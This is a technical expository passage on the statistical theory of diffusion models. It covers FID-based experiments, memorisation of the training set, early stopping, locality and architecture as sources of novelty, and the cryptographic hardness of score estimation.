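Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether diffusion models learn faster when d is small. They used BigGAN in the same way as Pope and colleagues, leaving either 10 or 100 noise coordinates free, and generated 11,000 pictures from each of three ImageNet classes: basenji dogs, soap bubbles and goldfish. They shrank the pictures to 28 by 28 pixels and trained a standard diffusion model on between 1,000 and 10,000 of them. After each training run, they compared 256 generated pictures with 256 of the 1,000 held-out pictures, and averaged the scores over ten repetitions.

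They scored the models by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute it, one feeds real and generated pictures to the image classifier Inception and records a list of internal features for each, usually 2,048 numbers. If the features of the real pictures have mean m and covariance Σ, and those of the generated pictures have mean m′ and covariance Σ′, then

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^(1/2)).

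This is the squared W2 distance between two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances.

The models trained on data with d = 10 had substantially lower FIDs at every sample size, and the gap widened slightly as the training set grew. Chakraborty and colleagues write that this "aligns precisely" with their theory. The direction of the effect matches the theory, but the experiment doesn't measure a rate exponent.

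The main problem is that FID compares only means and covariances, so two sets of images can match on both and still differ in other ways. The mean and covariance of a sample also converge at the rate n^(-1/2) whatever the value of d. With unlimited test images, the FID of a program that stores its training set would fall roughly tenfold between 1,000 and 10,000 training images, at both d = 10 and d = 100. Its W1 error would fall by about 21% at d = 10 and 2% at d = 100. FID therefore behaves like the metrics with very smooth test functions, whose rates don't depend on the dimension and can't distinguish learning from memorising.

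Small test sets also favour the simpler data. Even a perfect generator has a positive FID when we compare 256 of its pictures with 256 real ones, because the two sample means differ by chance. The expected squared difference is 2·tr(Σ)/256, which is larger when the pictures are more varied. Pictures with 100 free coordinates presumably vary more, so some gap would appear even if both models were perfect. Averaging ten tests reduces the noise but not this bias. However, the bias doesn't explain why the gap widened with n.

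The amount of training also differed. Each model made 50 passes through its data in batches of 64, so the models with 10,000 images received about 7,850 updates and those with 1,000 received about 800. Part of the improvement with n may come from longer training.

The experiment also didn't vary the ambient dimension, which was always 2,352, so it can't show that the number of pixels doesn't matter. Pope and colleagues tested this for classifiers by resizing BigGAN pictures to between 16 by 16 and 256 by 256 pixels, with all 128 noise coordinates free. The number of training images needed for a given accuracy hardly changed. When they instead varied the number of free noise coordinates from 16 to 128, the classifiers needed more training images for pictures with more free coordinates. Real datasets followed this pattern less closely, and Pope and colleagues concluded that intrinsic dimension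 matters but isn't the only factor. In both papers the synthetic data came from a neural network, so a smooth low-dimensional generator existed by construction, which isn't guaranteed for photographs.

Estimating W1 directly would be a more relevant test, but the estimate suffers from the same curse of dimensionality. If the constants are 1, the W1 distance between two independent sets of 256 real pictures would be about 0.57 at d = 10 and 0.95 at d = 100, which would hide most of the generator's error. A convincing test would need a low-dimensional distribution whose W1 distance from the model we can compute accurately. It would also need many sample sizes, so that we could read the exponent from the slope on logarithmic axes.

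### Good pictures and accurate distributions

The theorems bound the error in the whole distribution, including how often each kind of picture appears. Convincing photographs therefore don't show that a generator has learned a high-dimensional distribution, although the paradox is usually stated as if they did. A program that stores 1,000 photographs and shows one at random has perfect picture quality, but its W1 error at d = 30 is about 0.79. Storing all of ImageNet would reduce that error only to 0.63.

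Image generators also produce new pictures, but good quality alone doesn't guarantee novelty. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative Modeling of Weights* that models trained to generate neural network weights produced networks that worked well but were near copies of the training examples. Even a model whose pictures are both new and convincing may show some subjects far too rarely or not at all.

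In the theory, the task closest to producing new, plausible pictures is locating the surface, which takes fewer samples than estimating the density on it. If d = 30 and the constants are 1, finding a surface with s bounded derivatives to within 0.1 takes 10^(30/s) images, which is 10^10 for s = 3 and about 19,000 for s = 7. Matching the distribution on the s = 7 surface to within a W1 error of 0.1 takes a million images, even if the density has six derivatives. A generator that has to find only part of the surface could presumably use fewer than 19,000, but the minimax theorems don't cover that task.

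## How trained networks differ from the exact minimisers in the theorems

The theorems about diffusion models assume a network that has the lowest training loss in a class whose size depends on n and β. In 2026, Fu and colleagues still define their estimator as the exact minimiser over ReLU networks with a limited number of nonzero weights, about n^(d/(2β+d)) up to logarithms and factors that depend on D. For 32,768 images with d = 30 and β = 2, this formula gives about 10,000 nonzero weights. Practitioners use networks with millions or billions of weights, don't limit how many are nonzero, and stop gradient descent long before the loss reaches its minimum.

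Without a limit on network size, the exact minimiser reproduces the training data, so a large network can generate anything new only if training fails to reach the minimum.

### The exact score of a training set

If the network can be any function, the lowest loss comes from guessing, at each noisy point x, the average of the training points, weighted by how likely each one is to have produced x. With noise of size σ and no shrinking, the resulting score is

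ŝ(x) = (m(x) − x)/σ², with m(x) = Σ w_i(x)·X_i.

The weights w_i(x) are proportional to exp(−‖x − X_i‖²/(2σ²)) and add up to 1. This function is the exact score of the training set with noise added, called the empirical score.

Suppose the training set is two points on a line, −1 and 1. The weight on 1 is e^(2x/σ²) times the weight on −1, so the best guess is m(x) = tanh(x/σ²), which rises from −1 to 1 more steeply as σ shrinks. Suppose the true distribution is a standard Gaussian, which has the same mean and variance as the two points. The best guess under the true distribution is x/(1 + σ²). The table compares the two guesses at x = 0.3.

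| Noise σ | Guess from the two points | Guess from the true distribution | Score of the two points | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.030 | −0.030 | −0.030 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.15 | −0.009 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 2.1 | −0.24 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 17.5 | −0.29 |

At high noise the scores agree, because they depend on little more than the mean and variance. At low noise the empirical score pulls the point strongly towards the nearer training example.

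To generate a sample without randomness, we lower σ gradually, and each time σ falls by 1% the point moves 1% of the way to the current guess. If the point starts at x = 0.3 with σ = 1, the guess soon approaches 1. The point's distance to 1 then shrinks in proportion to σ, so it reaches 1 when σ reaches 0. Every point that starts above 0 ends at 1 and every point that starts below 0 ends at −1, so the sampler returns the training set. With the true score, the point that started at 0.3 would have ended at 0.21.

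The same thing happens with any number of training points. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) describe it as positive feedback, because the closer a sample is to a training example, the larger that example's weight and the harder it pulls the sample. In high dimensions the feedback starts while the noise is still large. Suppose two 32 by 32 colour pictures differ by 0.2 in a typical pixel value, so the distance between them is about 11. If we add noise with standard deviation 1 to every pixel value of one picture, the result looks like static, but the log odds in favour of that picture over the other are still 61 on average, with a standard deviation of 11. Mirafzali and Marinescu cite a similar finding by Bertrand and colleagues for flow matching on CIFAR-10, where the exact training-set velocity points to a single picture less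 than a fifth of the way from noise to data.

### Why a perfect fit only matches the raw sample

The triangle inequality bounds a model's W1 error by the distance from its output to the training set plus the distance from the training set to the true distribution. Better fitting can reduce the first distance to zero. The second is the error of the raw sample, which gives De Bortoli's n^(-1/D) bound. Oko and colleagues point out that no smoothness assumption could improve this bound, although d would replace D for data on a d-dimensional surface.

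The inequality also implies that a model whose output is within ε of the training set has an error of at least the raw sample's error minus ε. Past a certain point, lowering the training loss therefore makes the model worse. Yang contrasts this with regression, where a function that passes through every data point can still predict well elsewhere.

How the network differs from the exact minimiser also matters. Using the empirical score and stopping the sampler early gives only a Gaussian kernel estimator, whose samples lie far from the surface in high dimensions. Mirafzali and Marinescu report that Farghly and colleagues do better by smoothing the empirical score itself, as a stand-in for what training does.

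A flat surface shows why this works. The log density of the noisy training set is −‖v‖²/(2σ²), where v is the offset from the surface, plus a function of the position along the surface. If we average the log density over shifts of size b, the first term changes only by a constant, so samples stay as close to the surface as before. The second term becomes smoother, which fills the gaps between training points. Averaging the density instead, as a kernel estimator does, increases the thickness from σ to √(σ² + b²). With 3,072 coordinates, σ = 0.01 and b = 0.1, samples lie about 0.55 from the surface if we average the log density and 5.6 if we average the density. A network that learns a smoothed version of the score could therefore do much better than a kernel estimator, although this argument doesn't give a convergence rate.

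### Two networks trained on different faces

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested how much a trained network depends on its training images. They trained pairs of U-Nets on non-overlapping sets of 1 to 100,000 CelebA faces, then generated images from both networks starting with the same noise. With up to 100 images, each network reproduced its own training faces. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training faces but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble any in their training sets, and the denoising error was the same on training and test images at every noise level.

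This is strong evidence that the networks had stopped memorising, but weaker evidence that they had learned the true distribution, because two networks can agree and both be wrong. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance, meaning that the result hardly depends on the sample, and they note that this leaves open how large the bias is.

*Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) proves that a diffusion model with a linear denoiser generates a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of its training data. Two such models trained on separate large sets of faces would generate nearly the same distribution, because the sets would have similar means and covariances, but neither model would generate realistic faces.

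Linear theory may explain much of the agreement between real networks, according to Mirafzali and Marinescu's account of *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026). For the best linear denoiser, using a finite sample has on average the same effect as using the true covariance with additional noise. This shrinks low-variance directions too much and pulls samples towards the mean. Once U-Nets and transformers no longer memorise, their behaviour matches these predictions qualitatively.

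In minimax theory, an optimal estimator usually has bias and variance of the same order. If the variance in the experiment is nearly zero at 100,000 images, either the total error is tiny or the bias dominates, which would mean that the networks smooth more than an optimal estimator would. The similarity of the faces doesn't show which is true, because nobody knows the true density of faces.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore also examined image classes for which the best denoiser's behaviour is known from theory. Near any noisy image, a denoiser keeps some patterns and suppresses others. The patterns that trained networks keep oscillate along contours and within smooth regions. Keeping these patterns is nearly optimal for images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, and the networks' error on such images was close to the optimum.

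On images from a low-dimensional surface, the best denoiser at low noise keeps only the d directions along the surface. The trained networks came close to this but also kept some of the oscillating patterns, and so let through noise they could have removed. A trained network may therefore not make full use of the low-dimensional structure that the surface theorems assume, even when the data have it.

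### Stopping before memorisation starts

Large networks that could memorise their training data often don't, because training ends before they do. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on 128 to 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces of 32 by 32 pixels. They counted a generated face as memorised if its distance to the nearest training face was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They also tracked image quality by FID.

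For a network with 4 million parameters, the FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. Memorisation began after about 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and 10 million for 32,768. Between these two times, the network generated good faces without copying. The two times coincide at about 330 images, so with fewer images the network starts copying before it generates well. If the same proportion held for a dataset of ImageNet's size, memorisation would begin after almost 400 million steps.

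Bonnaire and colleagues also trained with every image in every step, and the time to memorisation still grew in proportion to n, so the delay doesn't occur merely because each image appears less often in a larger training set. Doubling the network's width roughly halved the number of steps needed to reach each stage.

The two-point example suggests a reason. At σ = 0.1, the true score is nearly a straight line with a slope close to −1, while the empirical score jumps from about −100 to 100 within roughly 0.02 as x crosses zero. Neural networks tend to learn gradual functions first and abrupt changes much later, which is known as spectral bias. With more training points, the empirical score has more of these jumps, and learning them all takes longer.

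Bonnaire and colleagues make this precise for Gaussian data and a simple network whose random first layer stays fixed while the second layer learns. Training then follows a linear equation, and the eigenvalues of a matrix determine how fast the network learns each part of the solution. These eigenvalues fall into two separate groups. The large ones correspond to the true score and don't depend on n. The small ones correspond to the details of the sample, and when the network has many more parameters than there are samples, the time to learn these details grows in proportion to n.

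In simulations of this network, the squared score error per coordinate between the two stages fell roughly as √(D/n). For a Gaussian distribution with unknown mean and covariance, the best estimators achieve a rate of D/n. With n = 100·D, these expressions are 0.1 and 0.01. Stopping early prevented memorisation in this model, but it didn't give the best possible rate even for an easy target.

For several families of generative models, Yang proves the stronger result that, with early stopping or a regularised loss, the W2 error or the Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most of order n^(−α), where α does not depend on the dimension. No estimator can achieve a faster rate than n^(-1/D) for arbitrary distributions on a cube, so this result can hold only for a restricted set of targets. The proof relies on networks that average over many simple units, so these targets are presumably the ones that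 such averages can represent efficiently, as in Cole and Lu's theorem.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested only networks with between 1 and 16 million parameters. They trained them with ordinary stochastic gradient descent instead of the more popular Adam algorithm, though on synthetic data Adam produced the same two stages in far fewer steps. FID compares only means and covariances, so a flat FID doesn't show that the network had learned the rest of the distribution.

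Early stopping also doesn't help with every kind of data. Zeng and colleagues tried it on models that generate neural network weights. For one of these models, the distance from a generated network to the nearest training example was 7.0 after full training and 7.4 after a third of the training, whereas separately trained networks were about 110 from their nearest neighbours. Changing the model's size and adding regularisation didn't substantially help either. The success with faces must therefore depend partly on how well the network suits images.

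Noise in the training labels is another possible explanation. Mirafzali and Marinescu cite a proposal by Vastola that this noise fills the gaps between training points. Bertrand and colleagues tested the idea by training on the labels' exact averages instead. Generalisation did not get worse and sometimes improved, so label noise is probably not the main reason models generalise on image data.

### Novelty from local windows

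Kamb and Ganguli attribute novelty to two properties of convolutional networks. The first is locality, which means that the score at a pixel depends only on a window around it. The second is translation equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Neither property is compatible with the empirical score, which compares whole pictures.

"An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models" derives the lowest-loss score under locality, meaning each pixel's score depends only on a window around it, and equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. With locality alone, each pixel weights the training pictures by how well they match the noisy picture within its window, so one corner of a new picture can follow one training picture while the opposite corner follows another. Equivariance alone permits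 only shifted copies of training pictures. With both, a pixel can follow any patch from any position in any training picture. In the final picture, every pixel equals the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

If the training set contains one all-black and one all-white picture, and the window is 3 by 3 pixels, the sampler can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. When the edges wrap around, any pattern of vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meets this condition, so two training examples of 32 by 32 pixels allow at least 65,536 possible outputs.

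The theory has one adjustable quantity, the window size at each noise level, which Kamb and Ganguli fit to the trained network. Given the same starting noise as a convolutional network, the theory predicts the individual pictures the network generates. For the best-matched architecture on each of four datasets, it explained a median of between 94% and 96% of the pixel variation. Late in sampling, the windows shrink to less than about five pixels, so distant parts of a picture develop independently. This explains why both the theory and the networks produced trousers with three legs.

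For a network with attention layers, which connect distant pixels directly, the figure was 77% on CIFAR-10, compared with 48% for the empirical score. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) independently reached the related conclusion that averages over training patches match trained denoisers better than the exact empirical denoiser does, except at the highest noise levels.

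### Architecture or data?

*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that locality comes from the training images and not from convolution. The best linear denoiser has no built-in window. It estimates each pixel from all the others, with weights determined by the correlations between pixels. On natural images, these weights are concentrated on nearby pixels. On aligned faces, where one eye can be predicted well from the other, they extend across the image. Trained networks show the same patterns. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu, Lukoianov and colleagues also altered these patterns by making imperceptible changes to the training images.

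Levine and Weiss object that neither the data nor locality is enough to explain the results. They trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and started each from the same noise. With more downsampling stages, each output pixel can depend on a larger part of the image.

| U-Net | Generated faces |
|---|---|
| Three shrinking stages (standard) | New and fairly realistic |
| Four shrinking stages | Mostly copies of training faces |
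| Two shrinking stages | Highly distorted |
| Three stages, fewer channels | Blurred |
| Three stages, edges that wrap around | Features no longer tied to their place in the picture |

The data were the same throughout, so the architecture must matter. The size of the window can't be the whole explanation, because the last two versions have the same window as the standard one. Some of the differences may come from how fast the networks learn, since Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger networks start to memorise sooner. Levine and Weiss conclude that diffusion models succeed only when the architecture's inductive biases match the true distribution. Lukoianov and colleagues disagree in part, but accept that architecture affects image quality.

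Locality also explains less for other kinds of model. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends Kamb and Ganguli's theory to discrete data. The extension works when the noise replaces symbols with random ones. For masked diffusion, where the noise hides symbols, locality and equivariance did not determine how the model generalises, so the paper adds what it describes as heuristic assumptions about the architecture and training.

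### From a preference to a rate

These accounts describe which distributions trained networks tend to produce. None of them yet provides a minimax theorem for realistic images, which would require an upper bound on the trained network's worst error over a class of distributions and a matching lower bound.

Locality comes closest, because Kamb and Ganguli give an explicit formula for the estimator. But Levine and Weiss note that with a fixed window size, the generated distribution depends only on the distribution of patches of that size. If two true distributions have the same patch distribution but differ in their overall arrangement, the model generates the same distribution for both, even with unlimited data. Its worst-case error over all smooth densities therefore does not tend to zero. In the two-picture example, if the true distribution contains only all-black and all-white pictures,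 the memorising sampler is exactly right and the creative one is wrong.

A second problem is that the local sampler still memorises patches when data are finite. A 5 by 5 colour patch has 75 values, and a million pictures contain about a billion such patches. Even if the patches were all independent, the raw-sample rate n^(-1/75) would give an error of 0.76 with constants of 1. Locality could explain a good rate only if the patches had a low intrinsic dimension or the network smoothed between them.

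*Localized Diffusion Models* (2025) starts with a class of local distributions, much as the theorems about factorisable densities do, and bounds the error for small groups of coordinates without any dependence on D. This result applies to networks designed for the class and does not establish whether ordinary training finds an equally good solution.

Some simple architectures do correspond to an exact class of densities. Levine and Weiss show that if the denoiser is a polynomial of degree k, the log density of the generated distribution is a polynomial of degree k + 1. This class has finitely many parameters, so a parametric rate is plausible. But with k = 3 and 3,072 pixel values, the log density has about 3.7 trillion coefficients, far too many to estimate from a million images without further structure.

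The near-optimality that Kadkhodaie and colleagues report concerns how fast denoising error falls as the noise falls. Suppose that, in a suitable set of patterns, the kth largest squared coefficient of an image falls as k^(−(α+1)). Then about σ^(−2/(α+1)) coefficients stand out above noise of size σ, and keeping only those gives a squared error of order σ^(2α/(α+1)). This rate does not measure how many training images a network needs to find the right patterns.

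Mirafzali and Marinescu describe one result, by Shen and colleagues, that gives a sample rate for imperfect scores. A coarsely learned score is enough to approach, at nearly the parametric rate, some distribution whose density near the surface is comparable to that of the true distribution, though the two need not be the same. Mirafzali and Marinescu add that no existing explanation predicts when a given model will start to memorise, which they list as an open problem.

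### Enough data but no feasible algorithm

The minimax rate is defined over all estimators, however long they take to compute. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (Song, 2024) proves that, for distributions called Gaussian pancakes, a modest sample contains enough information to learn the score, but no feasible algorithm can learn it if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

A Gaussian pancake distribution looks like an ordinary Gaussian in every direction except one. Along that secret direction, the mass lies in thin, evenly spaced layers. For suitable layer spacing and thickness, a number of samples polynomial in D is enough to find the secret direction by checking every candidate direction for layers. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with D. For D = 3,072, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 contains on the order of 10^3000 directions.

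Distinguishing pancakes from a standard Gaussian in polynomial time, even slightly better than by guessing, would solve lattice problems that new encryption standards rely on being hard. Song shows that a polynomial-time method for estimating the score accurately would make this possible. The score of a standard Gaussian is −x, while the score of pancakes has an additional component along the secret direction, so the estimate can be used to tell which distribution produced the data. An error that shrinks like 1/√(log D) is small enough for this.

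A residual network of moderate size can represent the score of the Gaussian pancakes, so capacity isn't the obstacle. Apart from a Gaussian factor, the density depends on a single direction, like an index model with m = 1. Structural assumptions of this kind can therefore remove D from the statistical rate and still leave a problem that no feasible training procedure solves.

The practical effect depends on how error is measured. The total variation distance between Song's pancakes and the ordinary Gaussian is above one half. But the W1 distance can be small, because moving each point of the Gaussian to the nearest layer turns it into thin layers, and the average move is only about a quarter of the spacing. Song notes that a sampler could output an ordinary Gaussian instead, and no polynomial-time test could detect the difference without the secret direction. Photographs could contain structure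 of this kind without anyone being able to find it, as with the cryptographic generators that fool GAN discriminators.

*DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (2025) extends the hardness result to the scores of general Gaussian mixtures by showing that accurate scores would make it possible to solve a density estimation problem already known to be hard. For easier mixtures, Mirafzali and Marinescu cite a proof by Shah and colleagues that gradient descent on the usual diffusion loss learns a mixture of two spherical Gaussians from a random start. The proof also covers mixtures with more components, if the components are well separated and training starts close to the solution.

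Conditioning on measurements can also make an easy sampling problem hard. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu, Gupta and colleagues construct distributions that a diffusion model can sample in polynomial time. But sampling from them given a few noisy measurements, as in reconstructing a picture from partial data, takes more than polynomial time if one-way functions exist, which most of cryptography assumes.
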